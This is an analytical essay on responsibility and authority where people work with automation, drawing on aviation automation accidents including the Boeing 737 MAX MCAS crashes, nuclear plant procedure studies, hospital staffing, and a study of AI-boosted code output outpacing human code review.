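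Three years before the Nagoya crash, another crew had fought an autopilot in the same way during a go-around at Moscow. The aircraft pitched up and down violently until the pilots disconnected the automation and recovered. Woods and Sarter wanted displays to warn crews when a person and a machine are competing for control of the same surface, but they noted that a sound every time the stabilizer moves might be too much.

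### Knowledge, displays or authority

Another possible explanation is that the pilots did not know their aircraft well enough. In the 737-300 simulator, experience clearly affected whether pilots could predict the reversion from vertical speed. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19 and 86 percent gave a complete and correct answer, depending on the event. Pilots who lacked only authority should have been able to explain what the automation had done.

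Mumaw, speaking for Boeing, proposed better training as the short-term remedy. He said airlines taught new pilots how to operate the automation, but not enough about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. He also wanted new displays, but they would take longer to reach the fleet.

Pilots may know how the automation behaves and still not apply that knowledge when they need it. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not think of it when planning to stop at 40 knots. Pilots also do not decide how much training they get. Training departments told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, partly because airlines were under pressure to shorten courses. A pilot can therefore be held responsible for a mistake with a mode that her employer chose not to teach her.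 She made the mistake because she lacked knowledge, but the managers and others who set the conditions of her work (the "blunt end") had authority over how much she knew.

Display design explains some accidents better than knowledge or authority does. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the automation was in vertical-speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots entered both values through the same display, where they looked almost alike. The crew had selected that mode; the automation had not switched to it by itself. The manufacturer later redesigned the panel. Another crew had made a similar mistake approaching San Diego in 1990, but a ground-proximity warning alerted them in time.

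Effective authority includes knowing enough to act, so every gap in a pilot's knowledge and every confusing display reduces it. The authority explanation could therefore be stretched to cover all of this, but an explanation that covers every possible mistake predicts nothing. A stricter test of whether a pilot lacked authority is whether she could have got the flight path she wanted in time if she had understood the mode perfectly.

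By that test, most of the reported surprises were failures of knowledge or display. A pilot who had known about the capture at Bangalore could have selected the lower altitude a few seconds earlier or chosen another mode. Nagoya is a mixed case, since an informed crew could have disconnected the autopilot, but not by the action that usually worked. The 1994 crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse, during a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, supports the authority explanation more strongly. The automation changed to a mode with no limit on how far it could raise the nose, and pitched the aircraft up to 32 degrees. The aircraft lost speed and stalled before the crew could take over. The manufacturer responded by limiting the automation's authority in that mode.

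The approach mode of the 737-300 also meets the test, in a milder form. Pilots could leave the mode by pressing the go-around buttons, by switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (the displays that guide manual flying), or by retuning a radio. None of these directly commands the aircraft to stay level and turn left. A better-trained crew would have left the mode sooner, but the altitude-hold button still would not have worked.

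## Field studies of organizations that separate responsibility from authority

An airline's training department limits what pilots can do in the cockpit when it teaches them only some of the automation's modes, even though no one from the department is on the flight. Woods and Cook describe such arrangements with two terms from the psychologist James Reason. People at the "sharp end", such as pilots, nurses and plant technicians, work directly with the hazardous process. The regulators, administrators, economic policy makers and technology suppliers at the "blunt end" control the resources and constraints of that work, and sometimes make conflicting demands.

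### Rules, staffing, targets and purchases

A rule can openly remove authority by forbidding practitioners to do something, but decisions about staffing, output and equipment usually leave formal authority in place and make it harder to use. If a hospital staffs two operating rooms for the weekend, a third patient has to wait, whatever the physician in charge thinks. If a company doubles a department's work without hiring anyone, its checkers have half as long for each item.

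Purchasing decisions can have a similar effect. Woods and colleagues describe an operation in which a patient's blood pressure fell dangerously after physicians set up drug infusion devices incorrectly. The setup was complicated, and the devices gave such poor feedback that the physicians found the fault only after its effects had ended. They saved the patient by treating the low blood pressure itself. A reviewer could blame them for the setup, but physicians at an operating table seldom decide which devices the hospital buys. The physicians in India and Singapore who wanted hospitals to share liability for mandatory AI systems made a related point.

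A captain has full authority to go back for more de-icing fluid, but whoever decides where to put the de-icing station can make it harder to do so. The fluid loses its effect while an aircraft waits to take off, and if the station is before the queue, a crew that goes back has to rejoin the queue and wait again. Woods and colleagues note several crashes in which crews accepted delays that proved too long.

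Managers also influence decisions by choosing whom to punish. In 1987 the crew of the US frigate *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which hit the ship with missiles. A year later the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacker. The Navy disciplined the captain of the *Stark* but not the captain of the *Vincennes*. Woods and colleagues thought this difference sent commanders an implicit but very clear message, presumably that wrongly holding fire would hurt their careers more than wrongly firing.

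Accidents often lead the blunt end to tighten its control. Woods and Cook observe that people who attribute a failure to erratic individuals call for retraining or removing those individuals, and for regimenting everyone else's work through policies, procedures and automation. Regimentation takes decisions away from the sharp end, which widens the gap between responsibility and authority unless responsibility for the results shifts too.

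Designers and managers at the blunt end have their own deadlines, budgets and superiors, which limit their power and put each of them at the sharp end of some other system. A plant manager who imposes a bad rule may be responding to a regulator she cannot refuse.

### Verbatim compliance at a nuclear plant

Larry Hirschhorn's 1993 study, which Woods and colleagues summarize, examined a rule of this kind at a nuclear power plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed and comprehensive work procedures. Managers at the plant then adopted a policy of "verbatim compliance", under which staff had to follow every written procedure exactly. Many regulators at the time believed this was the way to operate safely and avoid human error.

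The procedures were inevitably incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not anticipated. For example, a procedure might require a mechanic to drain a pipe through a valve that somebody removed last year. If he stops and applies for a change, the job falls behind. If he drains the pipe another way, he breaks the rule and may miss a reason for using that valve. If he skips the step, he may do the job badly.

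The staff were held responsible for the poor job, the lost production and the faulty improvisation. Operators, mechanics and technicians were licensed professionals who could be personally fined for errors. Hirschhorn wrote that they and their supervisors felt "accountable for events and actions they can neither influence nor control". They could request changes to a procedure, but the process was cumbersome and slow. Woods and colleagues found this unsurprising, because managers who granted changes freely might have seemed to undermine their own policy.

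The workers coped by developing what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The boss wanted the plant to run, so people quietly departed from procedures that would have stopped it. This suited the managers as long as nothing went wrong. If something did, the worker had broken a written rule and could hardly claim that anyone had authorized it. Secrecy probably also kept bad procedures in use, since nobody would correct a procedure that everyone claimed to follow.

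This is the clearest case of the double bind discussed so far, because the workers faced real penalties and lacked authority over their own methods. A study of one plant can establish that such a bind occurs, and the workers' accounts make its mechanism believable. The study cannot show how many plants had the same problem, or that the policy made this plant less safe. Showing that it did would require error or accident rates from a period or plant with a different policy.

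Woods and colleagues cite the study as evidence that splitting responsibility from authority leaves organizations less able to handle surprises. Their summary only partly supports this, because the workers apparently handled many surprises, though they had to break the rules to do it.

### The same rule at two other plants

Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, provides a comparison that Hirschhorn's study lacks. In 1992 and 1993 she studied how two plants, which she called A1 and A2, managed scheduled shutdowns, when crews refuel the reactor and do hundreds of repairs and tests. Both plants required workers to follow procedures verbatim, and both knew the procedures were incomplete. Bourrier's sociological tradition held that people never strictly obey formal rules, but she found that the workers at both plants complied.

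They could comply because they could get a procedure changed quickly. At A1, neither workers nor foremen had the power to change one, but certain engineers did, and the plant had as many of these engineers as foremen. During a shutdown, the engineers worked in the foremen's offices and usually handled requests very quickly. At A2, the foreman wrote the change himself with his crew. If the equipment was important for safety, a committee of top managers had to approve the change first. The committee met every morning, and at other times if necessary, partly so that delays would not tempt workers to get around the rule, as workers at a French plant had done. A mechanic at A2 explained that most of the time they had to change the procedure, because "if you fail to follow it you're in big trouble".

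The earlier model of overriding a machine can show why speed matters so much. Let p now be the chance, as the mechanic sees it, that the procedure is wrong. F is his penalty for following a wrong procedure, and O is his penalty for departing from a correct one. Asking for a change adds a third option, with a cost W to him for the delay. If his own solution always works when the procedure is wrong, asking is his best choice when

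W < pF and W < (1 − p)O.

Suppose an operator faces a penalty of 10 for following a wrong procedure and the same penalty for departing from a correct one. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the procedure is wrong, the expected penalty is 3 for following it and 7 for departing from it. If he thinks the chance is 80 percent, the expected penalties are 8 and 2. If the burden of asking is equivalent to a penalty of 1, he asks in both cases. If it is equivalent to 5, he follows the procedure despite his doubts in the first case and quietly departs from it in the second. A slow channel for changes could therefore produce both blind obedience and a covert work system at the same plant.

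A1 and A2 also matched responsibility with authority, but at different levels. A1 gave technicians little authority and expected little of them. An instrumentation foreman there said that a technician who notices a leak reports it, and that "the rest is beyond his scope of work". The union agreed that its members should take no initiative outside their defined jobs. A2 gave its crews more responsibility and more authority. Its foremen wrote procedures, and its craft workers took turns as quality inspectors.

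Bourrier wrote about reliability and did not discuss double binds, so this reading of her results is an inference. She considered both plants effective but did not compare their accident rates, and workers could have hidden some departures from procedure while she was visiting. Her two plants and Hirschhorn's one are too few to rule out other explanations for the difference between them. Still, her findings suggest that verbatim compliance alone does not cause the bind.

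### Two ways to fail with written guidance

Changing a procedure quickly is practical when a mechanic finds a missing valve, but not in an emergency that develops within minutes. Operators in such an emergency can follow written instructions that no longer fit the situation, or they can see that the instructions don't fit but adapt them badly. Researchers saw both errors among nuclear plant crews.

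Woods and colleagues analyze an accident that shows how hard it can be to avoid both. In a pressurized water reactor, a steam generator tube breaks, and radioactive water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into a second circuit that is normally clean. Radiation alarms on the second circuit usually make this easy to diagnose. But if a loss of electrical power has disabled the radiation monitors, the crew sees falling pressure and a falling water level, which look more like an ordinary loss of coolant. The remaining clue, an unusually high water level in one steam generator, takes time to appear. Data from real accidents and from simulations with experienced crews confirm that diagnosis takes much longer without the radiation signal.

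A crew makes the first kind of error if it is still using the instructions for a loss of coolant after that clue has appeared. If it abandons them on a hunch before the clue appears, it may make the second kind by shutting off equipment it needs. The crew has to change course at the right moment, which may not be specified in the written instructions.

Punishing both kinds of error can be fair. If the high water level had been obvious for an hour, a manager could reasonably ask why nobody acted on it. The double bind arises when managers judge the crew by the outcome, as outcome bias makes them likely to do. The crew could not have known the outcome, so it can be punished however it uses the instructions.

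More detailed instructions are only a partial remedy. Woods and colleagues point out that text written for exceptional cases gets in the way in ordinary ones, and mention an aviation incident in which a crew used about 26 procedures. People can also follow a precisely worded rule without serving its purpose. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #75*, describes a procedure at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that prohibited workers from applying a certain coating to components inside the reactor containment building. The workers took a component outside, coated it there, and brought it back in, which would have satisfied a manager who cared only about verbatim compliance.

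### A busy weekend in the operating rooms

Some hard choices at the sharp end are not double binds. In one incident that Woods and colleagues examine, an anesthesiologist was in charge of a weekend team of four physicians, three of them still in training. Five emergency operations were waiting, one of them in another building. A nurse insisted that this one go first, because her staff could not leave until it was over. Surgeons complained that their patients were getting worse. The main operating suite had enough nurses and technicians for only two rooms at a time.

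The hospital was also a major trauma center and had to be able to start a large emergency operation within ten minutes, so the general rule was to keep an anesthetist free. The anesthesiologist instead assigned everyone, including herself, to the waiting patients. No trauma alert was in effect, and it was fairly early in the day, while most trauma patients arrived late in the evening or in the early morning. She also wanted to finish the waiting cases so that people would be free by then. No trauma patient came, and the team completed all five operations. Many at the hospital regarded the situation as typical.

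Trauma that required immediate surgery occurred once or twice a week, and everyone was busy at the same time for about an hour. These figures from the account imply that the chance of such a case arriving in any given hour was roughly 1 percent, and it was probably lower at that time of day. She had to weigh this risk against the near certainty of making sick patients wait. But if the hospital took this risk for one hour every weekend, a trauma patient would arrive during one of those hours in roughly one year out of three.

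The anesthesiologist faced a goal conflict in choosing which patients went first. She had the authority to decide, but every option had a drawback. Telling her to put safety first would not have helped, because the safety of both the waiting patients and the possible trauma patient was at stake. Woods and colleagues loosely call such conflicts "double binds" when discussing the incident, but it is useful to distinguish them from responsibility-authority double binds because the two need different remedies. Hirschhorn's mechanics would have escaped their bind if managers had let them change procedures promptly, whereas the anesthesiologist could already set the order of operations and still faced a dilemma.

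Her position would have been closer to a double bind if the hospital had blamed her for the shortage of staff. The hospital required her to keep an anesthetist free, but on a busy day her team was too small to do that without delaying urgent cases. Reviewers could have cited the rule if a trauma patient had died waiting, or asked why an anesthetist was standing idle if she had followed the rule and an appendicitis patient had deteriorated. She could choose which patients waited but presumably not how many anesthetists the hospital employed, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the shortage.

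### A target for twice the output

Managers can also create a shortage by increasing the amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a public goal in June 2025 that engineers use AI tools to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

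The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing developers' output before and after they began using AI tools, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for part of this growth, increasing output by a factor of about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

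The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company moved much of the checking to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

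The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, and the total number of pull requests tripled. If both figures refer to the same periods, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures can miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. A silent approval is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

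The study did not examine who answers for a defect or mention the double bind, so any connection is an inference. A reviewer who approves a change has the formal authority to reject it, but with twice the load, she has less time to find a reason to. If she must later explain a defect in code she barely had time to read, she is in much the same position as the physician who cannot check a program's diagnosis. She would not be in a bind if the company accepted responsibility for changes it let through quickly, or if she could refuse work without penalty. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output, and decide in advance which changes need no human approval. Such a decision would at least make it clear that management, not an individual reviewer, chose to take the risk.

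### The case for strict procedures

Giving the sharp end more authority also has dangers. A technician sees one part of a plant, and a sensible repair there may cause trouble in a part he does not know about. The foreman at A1 defended his plant's restrictions by saying that many systems were too complex for technicians, who might not have the whole picture. Procedures can also contain lessons from accidents that happened before the current staff were hired.

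The 1986 accident at Chernobyl is an extreme example. In the half hour before it, the operators seriously violated the plant's procedures to keep the reactor in the right condition for testing an electrical safety device. Strict obedience would probably have prevented the accident that night. The reactor also had dangerous design flaws that the operators did not fully understand, but this strengthens the argument for obedience, because people who do not know why a limit exists are badly placed to judge when they can exceed it.

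When procedures are good, a worker who doubts one will usually be wrong, just as a physician who doubted a very accurate program would usually be wrong. A strict rule can also protect the worker. A mechanic under pressure to finish quickly can point to the required steps and refuse to skip any.

Central control let A1 prepare its shutdowns thoroughly but made its plans hard to change. The plant prepared each shutdown for eighteen months, studied alternative scenarios, and froze the plan four months before work began. Its planning center had almost a hundred people, compared with 37 in the planning service at A2. Managers discouraged even good improvements during the shutdown, because a late change could upset compromises that departments had spent months negotiating. Bourrier thought that without the constant help available to workers, the plant's resistance to changing plans could have put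 the whole shutdown at risk.

### Coordinating plans with judgement

Woods and colleagues accept part of this case. They write that organizations doing highly variable work cannot rely on routines alone, however much they invest in them, or on people's ability to adapt alone, so designers should work out how to coordinate the two. They cite the history of mission control during the Apollo program as a good illustration but do not develop it.

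They quote an exchange from Apollo 13 to illustrate the difficulty of committing to an action, and it also gives some idea of how this coordination worked. After an explosion, the spacecraft was losing oxygen pressure, and controllers had already shut a valve to one of its fuel cells. The controller responsible for the electrical system recommended shutting the valve to a second. That would close off two-thirds of the main spacecraft's power supply, and the flight director, Glynn Lunney, knew it could not be undone. He asked whether the pressure might be leveling off, and more than once whether the controller was sure. The controller consulted his support team again, they all agreed, and Lunney gave the order about 79 minutes after the explosion.

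Lunney had the authority to decide, and he could question specialists who knew the equipment far better than he did. They could recommend a drastic step without having to take it alone. None of them had to pretend that a standard plan still fitted. The explosion had already closed the valves to both fuel cells, so the order mattered less than anyone in the room believed, but nobody could have known that.

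One well-staffed control room is weak evidence about ordinary workplaces. Bourrier's two plants support the reply better, because they reconciled strict procedures with changing conditions during routine work, in different ways. Both needed people to make this possible, with engineers beside the foremen at A1 and senior managers available at almost any hour at A2. A utility that demands verbatim compliance but will not provide either leaves its workers to coordinate by themselves, at their own risk.

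## The Boeing 737 MAX accident reports

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to correct any failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which their manuals did not explain. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the crew. Two aircraft crashed less than five months apart after false sensor readings activated it, and 346 people died. The pilots had the authority to overrule MCAS and had switches that would stop it. Investigators still disagree about why this was not enough.

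### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Early in the design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls if it becomes too steep. Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter the tendency.

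MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the same surface that the automation moved at Nagoya. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer themselves, which is called trimming, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They can trim with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by turning a wheel by hand. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in degrees, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17.

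KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first crash, describes what triggered MCAS. The system activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using the sensor on its own side, and the computers alternated from flight to flight. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS even when the other sensor's reading was normal.

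The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If a pilot trimmed only partway back, the next MCAS movement began with the stabilizer still out of trim.

Suppose the stabilizer starts at 6 units, each MCAS activation moves it 2.5 units nose-down, and the pilot then trims it back 1 unit. After three rounds it is at 1.5 units, and the fourth activation drives it to the nose-down stop. If each activation lasts ten seconds, the pilot trims for five, and MCAS waits another five before activating again, the stabilizer reaches the stop a little over a minute after the first activation begins.

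On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active. This meant that, as at Nagoya, a natural way of taking control no longer worked.

### Why its authority grew and pilots were not told

In 2012, when Boeing first assessed the hazards, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall. The limit at high speed was 0.65 degrees.

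Boeing had classified an uncommanded MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and kept this classification after the change. Its engineers reasoned that high speed had always been the worse case and that the limit there had hardly changed. This reasoning is sound for one activation but does not cover a series of them. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft treats repeated MCAS commands as a separate safety issue, alongside the single sensor and the amount of trim.

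Boeing assumed that if the stabilizer moved by itself, the crew would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column growing heavy. They would then treat it as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a procedure they already knew from memory. They would not need to know which system had caused the movement, so telling them about MCAS seemed unnecessary. KNKT also quotes a rule that operating procedures must leave out information "not under the control of the crew". That would be a weak excuse for leaving out MCAS, since the pilots were supposed to be able to stop it.

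Boeing also had a commercial reason. It wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about when MCAS could operate. Those officials were responsible for deciding what training pilots needed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request.

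### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on the morning of October 29, 2018, with 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor, a second-hand unit that an engineer had installed the day before, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, seven hours behind Jakarta.

The false reading caused problems before MCAS activated. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, went off and continued for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds the first officer had reported that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. He asked a controller for the plane's altitude. The captain called for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond.

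The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33, and the automatic trim then ran for about ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed back to 4.7, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet. After one more long nose-down movement, the automatic trim ran only in bursts of a second or two, presumably from an older function that adjusts the stabilizer for speed. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the crew had unknowingly found a remedy. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS started again at 23:25:27.

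KNKT's chronology lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. The listed durations add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim. The pilots had to trim for longer because, with the flaps retracted, their switches ran the motor at its low rate while MCAS ran it at its high rate. By 23:30:42 the stabilizer was still at a manageable 4.8 units.

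Meanwhile the first officer was working through the airspeed checklist, which had taken him more than a minute to find. At 23:30:48 the captain asked him to take over. The chronology records no explanation of the trimming that had kept the aircraft level.

| Time | What happened | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down trim for 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
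| 23:31:08 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then first officer trims up for 1 | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:19 | First officer trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:36 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 23:31:46 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | – | – |
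| 23:31:53 | MCAS until the recording ends a second later | – | – |

In that last minute, the automation trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. He relied mostly on pulling back the control column, and by the end he was pulling with more than the 75 pounds of force that certification rules allow for short two-handed efforts in flight tests. At 23:31:36 he exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller about altitude, replied that it was okay.

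GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* quotes KNKT as describing a series of interactions between aircraft and crew that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve". The chronology fits that description, since the captain could evidently control the aircraft as long as he kept trimming, but neither pilot seems to have worked out what the captain was trimming against.

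### The crew that stopped it

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. Its captain had the same shaking column and disagreeing instruments. He compared the two pilots' displays, decided his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. He then checked the displays against the standby instrument, which confirmed his judgement. Another Lion Air pilot, traveling in the cockpit's spare seat, noticed the aircraft diving while the captain was reaching for the checklists.

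After the stabilizer had moved automatically three times, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that the stabilizer was running away and moved the cutout switches, which disconnected the trim motor and stopped the automatic trim. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

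This is strong evidence that a crew could overcome MCAS without having heard of it, but weaker evidence that an ordinary crew would. The captain had a third person watching in the cockpit, and he had handed over the flying, which left him free to think. Even so, he did not act when MCAS first moved the stabilizer, although Boeing had assumed a crew would.

He then flew on to Jakarta because none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. The column shook for about 96 minutes in all. In the maintenance log he reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He told his company that the trim had been "running to the wrong direction". The engineer cleaned and tested the parts related to the log entry and released the aircraft, and the next crew was not told how the previous one had stopped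 the automatic trim. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes KNKT's view that the flight was a serious incident that "should have been investigated".

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to all MAX operators. It described the effects a false angle-of-attack reading could have, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure, which required them to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The directive did not name MCAS, although Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

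On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Shortly after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. The captain's control column began to shake, and his airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's.

According to the NTSB, once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He fully reversed this second movement, but not the remainder of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary report mentions four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabilizer movements, so the switches seem to have blocked one.

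The pilots had done what the directive said, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The cutout switches had also disconnected the pilots' thumb switches for trim. That left only the hand-turned trim wheel, which the crew reported did not work.

The wheel was hard to turn because of air pressure on the tail. The stabilizer was pushing the nose down, while the elevators, held up by the pilots' pull, were pushing it up. Together they put a heavy load on the screw that the wheel drives. The load grows with the square of the airspeed,

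load ∝ V²,

so an aircraft at 350 knots puts almost twice as much load on the screw as one at 250. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft kept accelerating. The pilots could have reduced the load by letting go of the column for a moment while one of them turned the wheel, but this would have meant letting the nose drop while they were close to the ground.

About 32 seconds before impact, someone gave two brief electric nose-up inputs, which means the cutout switches were no longer off. The stabilizer moved slightly in response. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

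Boeing's bulletin to pilots, which KNKT reprints, included the option of using electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches. It did not require this step, which was critical in the Ethiopian crew's situation.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The NTSB compared these flights with Boeing's safety assessment, in which Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognize an uncommanded movement, would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the column. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions on the expectation that pilots would retrim so quickly that heavy forces would not last for "any significant duration". On Lion Air 610, the crew had to keep trimming against MCAS for more than six minutes.

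Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. The stick shaker did not activate, and no warnings appeared that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the engineers had not simulated the broken sensor that would cause all of these at once. The accident crews therefore had to pick out the runaway stabilizer from several other problems, which the test pilots did not have to do.

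None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. If nine crews in ten would respond that way, the chance of three independent crews all failing to do so is 1 in 1,000. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, since two of the flights drew attention because they crashed, and two of the crews had trained at the same airline. It still makes basing the design on that assumption hard to defend.

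In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already found that methods for predicting human error in a new design were unsatisfactory. The NTSB evaluated Boeing's assumptions in its 2019 report, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyze what the accident pilots did, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

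### Decisions at Boeing and the FAA

The FAA had also commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign regulators. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), helps to explain why nobody caught the flawed assumptions. Reuters quoted the panel as saying that nobody had evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted. One document might cover the trim motor and another the sensor, without either showing that one bad sensor could cause a shaking column, false airspeeds and repeated trim at the same time.

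The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and too little awareness of MCAS to judge how much of this work it could safely delegate. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did this work. They may also have been in a bind, because they answered to the FAA for the aircraft's safety and to Boeing for its schedule.

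The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) goes further in assigning blame. Its themes include production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA or airlines. If the finding is right, Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots six years before the first crash.

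The Democratic majority's staff wrote that report, so its language is more accusatory than an accident investigator's. But its finding that the FAA did not oversee MCAS adequately matches the technical panel's, and KNKT's account of the design history supports its criticism of Boeing's assumptions.

KNKT documents a smaller decision of the same kind. The MAX was supposed to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 percent of airlines had chosen that display, but Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The checklist for the message called for no action, which gives Boeing's decision some support, but the message would have directed a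 confused crew, or the engineer on the ground that night, to the sensors.

### The part played by the crews

A pilot could reasonably object that these reports make the crews sound helpless. The remedy was a procedure every 737 pilot was supposed to know from memory, and the captain on the earlier flight from Denpasar had used it.

The Lion Air first officer had a poor training record. Instructors noted weak situational awareness, difficulty flying manually, and a "wrong concept" of stall recovery. He could not recall the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. The captain had passed all his checks, but an assessor had written in 2017 that his work with other crew members needed improvement, and he handed control to the first officer at a critical moment. KNKT criticized both pilots, the airline's maintenance, and a Florida company that had repaired the sensor.

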